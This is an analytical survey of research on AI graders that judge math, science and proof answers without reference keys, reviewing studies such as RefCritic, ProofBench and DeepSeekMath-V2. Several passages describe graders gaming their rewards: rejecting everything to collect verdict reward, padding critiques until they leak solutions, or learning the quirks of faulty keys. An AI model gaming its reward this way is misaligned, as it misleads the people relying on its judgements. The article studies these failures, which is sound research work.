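The Hardest set is closer to an unsolved question than most hidden-key tests. The grader started as the same model that failed these problems 32 times, so it could seldom have solved them first and compared answers. Its feedback still led to right answers in roughly 260 of 4,800 loops. A smaller trained grader, with 4 billion parameters, half as many as Qwen3-8B, also did well, reaching 26.4% on the Hard set. This suggests that the grader need not be as strong as the solver, although all these problems resemble the ones it trained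 on.

The grader may simply have learned to reject more solutions. The solver got fewer than one in five training problems right, so unless someone rebalanced the data, a grader could earn at least 80% of the verdict reward by rejecting everything. Strictness alone would also help in this test, because the loop stops at the first acceptance and a stricter grader gives the solver more tries. But a grader trained only on the verdict reward had the same incentive, and it helped only slightly. Wu and Raghunathan also compared graders at equal coverage, with each accepting the same share of solutions. The trained grader's precision was three to five times the untrained grader's, which greater strictness cannot explain. Most of the solutions it accepted could still be wrong, however. If the untrained grader's precision were 5%, the trained grader's would be 15% to 25%.

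In the test with true verdicts, trained feedback beat untrained feedback by 3.2 points on the Hard set. When each grader supplied its own verdicts, the difference was 6.8 points. If the effects simply add, better feedback accounts for a little under half of the 6.8-point gain and better verdicts for the rest.

Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding the quality of feedback directly, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did, but this had little effect. They had no access to DeepSeek's second grader, which checks alleged faults, and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's system.

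They also trained the solver inside the loop, rewarding it when its final answer matched the key. They started from a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve, which reached 30.4% after 20 rounds. Training it with feedback it gave itself, without any grader training, raised this to 39.4%, and training it with the trained grader's feedback raised it to 43.3%, so most of the gain came from practice at revising. The solver's first attempts, before any feedback, also improved from 23.7% to 29.8% and 31.2% respectively.

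### Science: the same recipe with new keys

The science questions come from SciKnowEval, a collection covering biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Without a grader, Qwen3-8B got 11.5% right on the Hard set and 1.5% on the Hardest. With the trained grader, it got 42.4% and 21.0%.

The paper and Wu and Raghunathan's project page both describe applying "the same recipe" to SciKnowEval, and the recipe includes training with references. Neither describes the training split, but the grader was probably a new one trained on science questions with keys, and almost certainly not the mathematics grader. If so, the experiment shows that the method works in a second field. It doesn't test whether a grader trained in one field can work in another, which would have required running the mathematics grader on the science questions.

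The size of the gain is also a little suspicious. An 8-billion-parameter model with a grader of the same size got more than twice as many of the Hardest questions right as Qwen3-235B, which scored 8.0% alone. Qwen3-235B also did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B, which we wouldn't expect if these questions were mainly hard science. Picking questions that a model never gets right also picks out questions with odd wording, unusual answer formats or faulty keys. A grader trained on keys from the same collection could learn what kind of answer those keys tend to have and steer the solver toward it. That would raise the test score but wouldn't help on a question without a key.

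Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to code, open-ended reasoning and larger models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adapts it to graders that choose between two answers. In this version, the teacher sees a reference rubric, and the student has to write its own.

### RefCritic: rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

A grader can also learn from what happens after its critique, without imitating an informed teacher. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those with the right verdict. One of these graders gave the right verdict 80.6% of the time on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but its critiques raised the solver's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

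They then trained the grader with reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for a right verdict. When it correctly rejects a wrong solution, the solver writes eight revisions, and the grader also earns the fraction of them that are right. A correct rejection that leads to two right revisions out of eight earns 1.25. To save computing, they used the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then both rewards for another 300. The solver's success rate after one revision rose to 21.2%. For a stronger reasoning model, it rose from 49.1% to 56.3%.

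The revision reward contributed less than the name RefCritic suggests. When Tang, Xiang and colleagues ran the last 300 steps with only the verdict reward, the weaker model still reached 19.6%. On the other two mathematics sets, the revision reward added 1.3 and 2.1 points. These results fit poorly with Wu and Raghunathan's finding that verdict rewards barely help. One possible reason is that RefCritic's graders learned to write longer critiques. The weaker model's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which leaves enough room to solve the problem again. Before fine-tuning, Tang, Xiang and colleagues screened out critiques that risked giving away the solution, but the reward doesn't discourage the grader from giving it away later.

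Unlike Wu and Raghunathan, they did test a mathematics-trained grader in other fields. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions on which SCRIT made no progress. The figures are success rates after one critique and revision, in per cent:

| Test and solver | No critique | Untrained critique | RefCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, weaker solver | 18.9 | 20.9 | 22.9 |
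| LiveCodeBench, stronger solver | 51.0 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| GPQA, weaker solver | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| GPQA, stronger solver | 58.7 | 57.7 | 59.3 |

The training therefore transfers, at least to hidden-key questions, but the effect is small. In programming, trained critiques achieved about 2 points more than untrained ones. In science, revisions hardly improved on the original answers. RefCritic's verdicts transferred better to science. When RefCritic removed the answers it judged wrong and the stronger solver took a majority vote over the rest, accuracy on GPQA rose from 61.6% to 65.1%. Filtering with the untrained grader lowered it to 60.6%.

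### A critic of machine-learning ideas

Unlike a reference solution in mathematics, the result of an experiment may be impossible to work out by careful thought, and nobody knows it until someone runs the experiment. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained graders to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its score, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Testing a change can require a full training run, so even a mediocre prediction could save money.

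Bai and colleagues first had their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write eight critiques of each idea without seeing the outcome, and kept one that predicted it correctly. If all eight were wrong, they ruled out the most common wrong prediction and asked for eight more. If those were wrong too, as happened for 23.9% of the examples, they revealed the outcome and asked for reasoning that led to it. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on these critiques, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct predictions.

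On 1,500 ideas with hidden outcomes, the trained graders were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, against 46.6% for Gemini. The trained graders' scores are only a few points above the roughly 58% that a grader would get by always predicting "improve", since about 58% of the ideas in the pool that supplied the test were improvements. The test also favours the trained graders over Gemini, because two-thirds of it is ideas whose outcomes Gemini had already failed to predict in eight attempts. On the remaining third, Gemini scored 72.4% and the trained graders 69.0% and 71.4%.

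Having the grader choose which ideas to run is a more useful test. For each experiment, Gemini proposed 16 ideas and the grader picked one. On 20 tasks that Bai and colleagues had kept out of the graders' training, the final programs scored an average of 30.4 without a grader, 32.5 and 32.7 with the two untrained Qwen models as graders, and 34.2 with either trained grader. Training added about 1.6 points on these new tasks, which were all in machine learning.

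Bai and colleagues also tried a version much closer to self-trained verification, in which the grader kept learning during the search. After each round, the grader was trained on critiques it had written without seeing the measured scores, with a copy of itself that could see them as the teacher. Across four tasks and two sizes of grader, this improved the final program in all eight comparisons, while rewarding the grader for correct predictions instead improved it in only four. Bai and colleagues suggest that as a program gets better, fewer changes improve it further, so a grader can earn most of the reward by predicting that every idea will fail.

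## Short factual answers: does a grader without the key just solve the question again?

Unlike a long solution, an answer such as "1347" or "option C" has no steps to critique, so a grader without the key seems able to judge it only by answering the question itself and comparing. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this hypothesis into a model that experiments can test.

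### The re-solving model

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them right. The grader works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts the submitted answer if the two match. When the grader's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, regardless of which answer was submitted.

If the submitted answer is right, the two match whenever the grader solves the question, so the grader accepts with probability c. If the submitted answer is wrong, the grader must miss the right answer, which has probability 1 − c, and then land on this particular wrong answer out of k − 1. Therefore

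$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})=c,\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{1-c}{k-1}.$$

If a grader judges answers by solving the question again, and it solves 70% of four-option questions, it accepts 70% of right answers and 0.3/3 = 10% of wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues measure a grader by its AUC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the model,

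$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\left(1+c-\frac{1-c}{k-1}\right),$$

which is 0.8 for the grader above. A grader that solves only 25% of four-option questions accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts are worthless. To be of any use, it must solve more than 1 in k. With free-form answers, k is so large that two independent mistakes almost never coincide. The grader then accepts hardly any wrong answers, but it still rejects every right answer that it could not find itself.

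Real graders and answerers often make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the chance that, when the answerer is wrong, the grader reaches the same wrong answer. The AUC is then ½(1 + c − ρ). Suppose a grader solves 40% of four-option questions and makes the answerer's mistake whenever it fails. It accepts 40% of right answers (c = 0.4) and 60% of wrong ones (ρ = 0.6), so its AUC is 0.4. That is worse than a coin toss, which scores 0.5, even though the grader solves more questions than the 25% it would get by guessing. The swimming-pool question may be an example, since any grader that left out the air would also get 4.2 million newtons.

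The formula without ρ is therefore an upper limit, and Chen and colleagues apply it only to questions with a single right answer. They exclude grading with a rubric or with outside evidence, either of which gives the grader a standard it did not have to work out. They also exclude quick local checks. For example, a grader can reject a force given in pascals without knowing what the force is, because pascals measure pressure.

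### Testing the ceiling

Chen and colleagues tested the model on answers by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They estimated c by having each grader answer the questions itself, and counted a question as unsolved if the grader ran out of space before answering. Counting unfinished questions this way affects the estimate a good deal. Claude Sonnet, a larger model, correctly answered 84% of the GPQA science questions it finished, but 63% of all of them.

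A grader that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would also have an AUC above 0.5, because easy questions attract more right answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question where they could. On factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. They could not do this for GPQA because each question had only one answer to grade.

| Questions | Grader | Solves alone | Ceiling on AUC | Measured AUC |
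|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual, free-form | Sonnet | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual, free-form | Haiku | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Haiku | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Haiku fell furthest below the ceiling on the factual questions. It was grading its own model's answers, so shared mistakes are a likely cause. But it also graded its own model's answers on GPQA, where it beat the ceiling by 0.10. Chen and colleagues suggest that easy questions inflated the GPQA AUC, or that seeing a worked answer helped Haiku solve questions it could not solve alone. The second explanation is plausible, but it makes the ceiling hard to refute, because it could apply to any grader that beats the ceiling.

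The prediction for the weakest graders is easier to test. A grader that solves the questions no better than chance should also grade them no better than chance. Sonnet's result in mathematics fits this. Four graders from other companies solved 8% to 21% of the same five-option problems, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. The two lowest, 0.31 and 0.32, suggest that those graders tended to score wrong answers above correct ones, as we would expect from shared mistakes. Solving more than 1 in k questions did not guarantee good grading. Three small graders solved 26% to 42% of the GPQA questions, but their AUCs there were between 0.47 and 0.55.

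In a small further experiment, graders decided which revisions of an AI agent's written instructions to keep. In mathematics, the grader kept half of the harmful revisions, and the agent ended with a score of 0.24, compared with 0.35 when the decisions were random. On factual questions, a grader with an AUC of 0.74 kept no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the good ones. The agent ended with a score of 0.83, which was no better than the 0.88 from random decisions and below the 0.91 from using the key. Each figure averages only two or three runs.

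### Questions about solar cells that nobody can answer by thinking

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested graders on 755 questions that can't be answered by careful thought alone. The questions concern solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. One type asks for the median of some measurement over many published devices. Han and colleagues computed the answer keys from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered each question. One answered from memory, four searched the literature, and one could also query the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right.

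Three graders marked every answer twice, once with the key and once with only the question and the answer. Cohen's κ measures how well their marks agree with the true verdicts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | Right answers rejected (%), with key → without | Wrong answers accepted (%), with key → without | κ, with key → without |
|---|---|---|---|
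| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 → 30.7 | 0.1 → 11.1 | 0.98 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.6 → 41.1 | 10.3 → 45.7 | 0.67 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 → 22.4 | 17.0 → 58.0 | 0.62 → 0.11 |

Without the key, Opus gave the right verdict 84.9% of the time, but a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 79.6%. About 38% of the answers that Opus accepted were wrong.

Re-solving explains these results only in part. Opus could not have computed many of these statistics itself, so if it had only re-solved the questions, it should have rejected most of the right answers. It accepted 69% of the right answers, so it must have used something else. One clue was probably the kind of system that wrote the answer. The system with database access was right 52.6% of the time, and the one working from memory only 4.2%. Most batches also held answers from a single system, which would have made the difference easier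 to notice.

Opus accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers and about 84% of its right ones (the second figure is inferred from the reported totals). That gap is 38 points, compared with 58 points across all the answers, so some of Opus's apparent skill at judging answers was skill at recognising good systems. On questions that compared materials or asked about trends over the years, its verdicts were barely better than chance.

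Outside evidence is one of the exceptions that Chen and colleagues allow, but how much it helps depends on the evidence. Giving Opus up to eight retrieved passages raised κ only from 0.56 to 0.58, because eight passages aren't enough to determine a median over hundreds of papers. For the database system, Opus also saw the queries and their results, which helped more. If a query computed a mean when the question asked for a median, Opus could now catch the error by checking that step, without knowing the right number. It accepted 26.0% of that system's wrong answers instead of 46.6%, but it also rejected 24.2% of the right ones instead of roughly 16%.

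The two Qwen graders, working without the key, ranked Qwen3-14B answering from memory as the best of the six systems. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. A Qwen grader would find these answers plausible for the same reasons that led Qwen3-14B to write them.

### Graders that can solve a question and still misjudge it

If graders re-solved every question, they would grade well on the questions they can solve and badly on the rest. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 11 models on 21 subtasks. Each model answered the questions and graded answers from three weaker models. Models that solved more questions were generally better graders. Within a single model, however, whether it solved a question was only weakly related to whether it graded answers to that question correctly.

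Lin and colleagues measured the link with a partial correlation that controls for whether the graded answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. By comparison, the model of Chen and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.73 for a grader that only solves the question again, assuming it answers 70% of ten-option questions correctly and half of the answers it grades are right.

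These graders mostly accepted too many answers, so the lack of a link doesn't mean that they had some better method. On average, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Even strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% at spotting wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions that they had solved themselves.

When Lin and colleagues put the grader's own earlier answer into the prompt as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, this improved verdicts only for graders that solved more than about half of the questions. Weaker graders were comparing answers with a reference that was usually wrong.

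*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in graders that choose the better of two answers. On questions they could solve, the graders chose the wrong answer 15% to 35% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In one question, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. As a grader, it then praised an answer that used (2, 2) and rejected the one that used (8, 2).

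Sun and colleagues attribute such errors to the model becoming worse at solving questions when it is asked to evaluate. Chen and colleagues propose the opposite for Haiku on GPQA. Both effects could be real, since a submitted answer can help a grader recall a fact or mislead it. When given the true answer, every grader chose correctly about 95% of the time, regardless of its own ability.

S2J trains a grader to solve the question before it judges. A right solution earns 0.5, and choosing the better of two answers earns another 0.5. For questions without a key, a separate reward model scores the grader's own solution, which earns its 0.5 if its score is closer to the better answer's than to the worse one's. Training on 20,000 pairs cut the share of solvable questions that the grader misjudged from 37.3% to 21.1%. That share fell to 30.4% when only choices were rewarded and rose to 44.5% when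 only solutions were, so the grader had to learn to use its solutions as well as produce them.

Training on mathematics alone narrowed the gap just as well, to 20.9%, and raised accuracy on a broader set of questions with right answers from 56.7% to 62.8%. But agreement with human preferences, on questions that often have no single right answer, fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Agreement rose to 64.3% only after Sun and colleagues added general-knowledge questions and human preferences to the training data. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that training with keys can make a grader worse at other kinds of question.

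### Letting another model do the solving

A grader that can't solve a question can still compare two answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models. These models return probabilities for a fixed set of options in one pass, without writing out any reasoning, so they have little opportunity to re-solve a hard problem. On JudgeBench, which pairs a right answer with a wrong one, they chose correctly between 67% and 85% of the time.

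GPT-5.6 then wrote a short reference answer for each question, and the decision models only had to say whether a submitted answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 now scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, roughly matching the 93.1% GPT-5.6 scored when it reasoned and chose between the answers itself. Reasoning before answering also raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, from 65.6% to 84.0% on the same pairs.

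The reference was less useful where many answers are acceptable. On another test, graders choose the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Kev-4B, one of the smaller decision models, scored 80% on mathematics questions with a reference and 73% with a checklist of requirements. On instructions that require a precise format or wording, it scored 28% with a reference and 50% with the checklist. On questions about whether an answer stays on topic, it scored 70% with a reference and 93% when it only had to choose the best of the four.

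These drops don't show that extra information harms a grader, because the test also replaced the original question with a less relevant one. Kev-4B had to judge only whether the final answer agreed with a reference of at most three sentences, and an answer can agree with the reference and still ignore the requested format.

Graders also follow wrong references, as the false solutions in the physics study showed. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the values that AI agents pass to software tools, such as the ID number of a rental car. In 257 cases they moved the right value into a list of search results, then cut the list so that the grader could see a wrong value but not the right one. The AUC of four graders fell from 0.92–1.00 to 0.40–0.49. These graders tended to prefer the wrong value they could see, whereas a careful re-solver would have noticed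 that none of the visible entries matched the request.

Ma and colleagues then had another model read the full history, without seeing the submitted value, and write what the value should be. With this reference, every grader's AUC was at least 0.98. On the original benchmarks, two of the graders wrote their own references from the shortened history, but they gained at most about 3 points because they still lacked the information they needed. Ma and colleagues also replaced the right value in the reference with a wrong one. On two of three benchmarks, the graders then accepted right values less often, by 15 to 57 points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points.

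### How far training with keys can help on a new question

By default, graders without an answer key often accept an answer that looks plausible or matches a value they can see, instead of solving the question again. But none of these experiments shows a grader reliably telling right short answers from wrong ones unless it could solve the question, check part of the answer or consult a good reference.

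Training with keys can bring a grader closer to that limit. S2J did this by rewarding the grader for solving first and then judging correctly. RefCritic, with its longer critiques, may have improved partly in the same way. Training can also teach local checks that carry over to questions the grader can't solve. For example, a grader that has learned to check whether a calculation used the mean or the median can do so for any set of records, though this check doesn't give it the median's value.

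If a grader can solve only 30% of a set of new four-option questions, and training has already taught it to make full use of its own solutions, it would accept 30% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. If a tenth of the submitted answers were right, an eighth of the accepted ones would be right, which is hardly better than choosing at random. More training with keys to other questions would help only if it made the grader better at solving the new ones or gave it something else to check.

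Longer answers give the grader more to check. This may partly explain why models in the UQ project were better at validating answers to very hard questions than at producing them. A proof gives the grader more to check than most answers do, because it sets out every step the grader needs to examine.

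## Mathematical proofs: marking with and without a reference solution

A final-answer key is much less useful for proofs than for short answers, because a proof problem may have no final answer to put in the key. For example, one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, given positive integers k and d, all the digits of $n^k$ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd number n.

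A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) does have a final answer. It asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ is the same for every large enough n. The only pair is a = b = 1. A student could guess this by trying small numbers, but almost all the work is in proving that no other pair is possible. A grader that only compared final answers would accept the guess without that proof.

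Practice with final answers doesn't seem to teach a model to grade proofs either. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious errors. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LeanPRM*. They gave three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same amount of reinforcement learning on different material. The first learned to solve problems and was rewarded for matching the final answer. The second learned to grade from PRM800K, a set of solutions to final-answer problems whose individual steps people had labelled. The third learned to grade from proofs whose steps a model had written in both prose and Lean, so that Lean's proof checker could label them.

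| Training of Qwen3-4B | Grading olympiad proofs | Finding errors in solutions with final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems, rewarded by final answer | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Human step labels, solutions with final answers | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels, proofs | 66.4 | 74.9 |

The first column of scores is balanced accuracy in per cent, and the second is an F1 score like the one in SCRIT's error-finding test. Training on one kind of material mostly improved grading of that same kind. Training on human labels for solutions with final answers added 8.7 points on similar solutions but only 3.2 on proofs.

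This is some of the most direct evidence on transfer to proofs, though it doesn't quite test the methods described so far. The copy trained with final answers practised solving, whereas SCRIT's model practised criticism. The PRM800K problems are also much easier than olympiad problems, and that difference may explain some of the shortfall.

### ProofBench: the same graders with and without a key

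For a proof, the answer key is usually a complete reference solution, a mark scheme listing what earns points, or both. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much each helps a grader. Their test set, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in all. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale.

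Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the mark schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case, 2 for a pigeonhole argument, 2 for deducing that a certain polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for showing that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct. A proof that stops after the pigeonhole argument can earn at most 3 of the 7 points.

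The experts treated the schemes as guides and gave credit for other valid approaches. When two of them marked the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. They could consult an AI-generated judgement before deciding on a mark, which may have brought their marks slightly closer to those of AI graders.

Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table shows three of them. Each cell gives the mean absolute error in points, with the bias in brackets. The bias is how far the grader's marks were above the experts' on average.

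| What the grader sees | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution and scheme | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| Scheme only | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| Solution only | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
| Neither | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.71 (+1.03) | 2.84 (+2.58) |

Ma and colleagues did not train any of these graders. Their experiment shows how much worse graders mark without a key, but not whether training them with keys would make up for it.

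The loss may be larger on problems the grader has never seen. Most of the ProofBench problems were public before the models' training data ended, so a grader may have memorized a solution that is not in its prompt. All three proof-writing models scored higher on the older problems, although the newer ones may also have been harder.

Without a key, the main error is marking weak proofs too high. On proofs that the experts marked 0 to 2, o3 gave about 1.7 points too many. On proofs marked 5 to 7, it marked too low, giving about 0.8 points less than it did with the key.

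For example, o3 gave one of its own proofs, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, 1 point with the key and 7 without it. With the key, it found that an inequality the proof relied on fails in some cases. Without the key, it called the proof "essentially correct". Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs for which the marks with and without the key differed most, and found that 80% were polished arguments with a fundamental logical error.

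Without the key, o3 gave proofs 1.4 points too many on average on problems it could barely solve itself. We would expect this if graders judge proofs partly by solving the problem again. But most proofs of such problems are weak, so general leniency towards weak proofs could produce the same figure.

Leniency causes the most error when nearly every attempt fails, as usually happens with unsolved problems. Ma and colleagues had two small models attempt 36 of the problems. About 70% of the proofs scored zero, and the average mark was about 0.85. Without a key, o3's average error on these proofs was 1.76 points, roughly twice that of a grader that gives every proof zero. With the solution and the scheme, its average error was 0.49.

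### What a mark scheme adds

The scheme alone was more useful than the solution alone for all six graders. It also gave a slightly smaller error than the scheme and solution together for every grader except o3. This may be because adding the solution to the scheme raised every grader's marks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The increase helped o3, which had been too harsh with only the scheme, but four of the other five graders were already too generous.

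The scheme helps partly because the experts used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a newly generated scheme, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 if Gemini had written the new scheme and to 1.20 if o3 had. With no scheme, it was 1.33. More than half of the scheme's benefit therefore disappeared when the wording and the division of points changed, although the exact fraction is uncertain because the samples are small. Whether a pigeonhole argument deserves 2 points or 3 is a convention that a grader can't deduce from mathematical skill. Such conventions matter less for an unsolved problem, where people mainly want to know whether the proof is valid.

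A reference solution can also mislead a grader when the proof takes a different route. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, address this by collecting many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then works in five steps:

1. It sorts the reference solutions into groups of similar ones.
2. It finds the group that most resembles the proof it has to mark.
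3. It breaks that solution down into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. It divides 7 points among these parts, which gives it a mark scheme.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by comparison with the solution, and awards the points.

The table shows the mean absolute error on two sets of model-written proofs. The version in the last row awards points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference, or equivalent ones.

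| What the grader uses | 2025 IMO and USAMO | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched solution and its own scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Giving every proof the average mark would have produced an error of 1.87 on the first set and 1.68 on the second. The grader without a key had a larger error on both sets, even though its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67 and 0.60. It ranked the proofs fairly well, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points.

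The matched solution helped only a little until the grader turned it into a marking scheme. The grader wrote its own schemes, so the gain can't have come from access to the human markers' division of points. Splitting a proof into parts and marking each one seems to help in itself. We don't know how much the matching contributes, because the comparison didn't include a grader given a randomly chosen reference solution.

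Some models grade leniently even with a good marking scheme. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade proofs of 272 university-level problems, using schemes that experts had revised. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 marked up to 0.18 higher than the experts on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

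More recent models still do worse on average without a key. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to make 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with a version of κ that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts reached 0.76. All 14 models scored below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. The average gap between the two conditions was only 0.06, partly because some smaller models did better without the key. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

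They also fine-tuned two Qwen models on similar proofs with machine-planted errors. The training examples included some with the key and some without it.

| Grader | Agreement with key, before → after | Agreement without key, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |

Training helped the models use a key, but without one their agreement with the experts was still close to chance. Without a key, the larger model marked 3.4 points too low on average before training and 0.2 points too high afterwards. Like the physics graders that saw sample essays, it had learned roughly how high marks should be overall, but not which work deserved higher ones. This is discouraging because the training included examples without a key and covered the same six problems. But the models had to give their marks without reasoning first,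 and a grader that can work through a proof might learn more.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: learning from experts' marks

DeepSeek's grader was trained and used without answer keys, so it doesn't have to adjust to losing them. It receives a problem, a proof and the same scoring rules for every problem: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. It still has to apply what it learned from proofs that experts marked to proofs that they didn't.

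Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 competition problems. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts marked a random sample of these proofs, and the researchers trained the grader on that sample.

The second grader, which guards against invented faults and which Shao and colleagues call a meta-verifier, learned from experts' scores for the first grader's reports. Each report got 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the alleged faults were real and justified the mark. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the second grader's score into the first grader's reward:

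$$R = R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{score}}$ is the reward for coming close to the expert's mark, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second grader's score for the report. If the grader correctly gives a bad proof 0 but justifies the mark with invented faults, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0, so the grader's total reward is 0.

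On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 needs some caution, because the second grader both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so neither would reflect a fault it can't recognise. Still, better reports help a model that revises its proofs, even when the marks don't improve.

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

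1. The grader writes several independent reports on each proof.
2. Whenever a report alleges a fault, the model checks that report several times, and a majority of the checks decides whether it stands.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest mark stand, the proof gets that mark. If no alleged fault stands, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Suppose each report independently has a 10% chance of identifying a subtle error. Eight reports will all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. More reports also produce more false alarms. If each report on a correct proof has a 5% chance of containing a false alarm, 64 reports will produce at least one for 96% of correct proofs, so the checks in the second step are essential.

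Repetition doesn't help with an error the grader can't recognise. A proof with such an error gets a 1 and goes into the training data as correct. Shao and colleagues say their quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

The finished system can write a proof, check it up to 64 times and revise it. Experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. When it fully solved a problem, its proof passed all 64 checks, and when it didn't, it usually identified real faults in its proof. This is good evidence that a grader can work without a reference on hidden-key problems at competition level. But the same model wrote and graded the proofs, so it was mostly approving solutions to problems it could solve. Shao and colleagues also don't compare the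 grader with an untrained one on proofs marked by people, so we can't tell how much the expert marks contributed.

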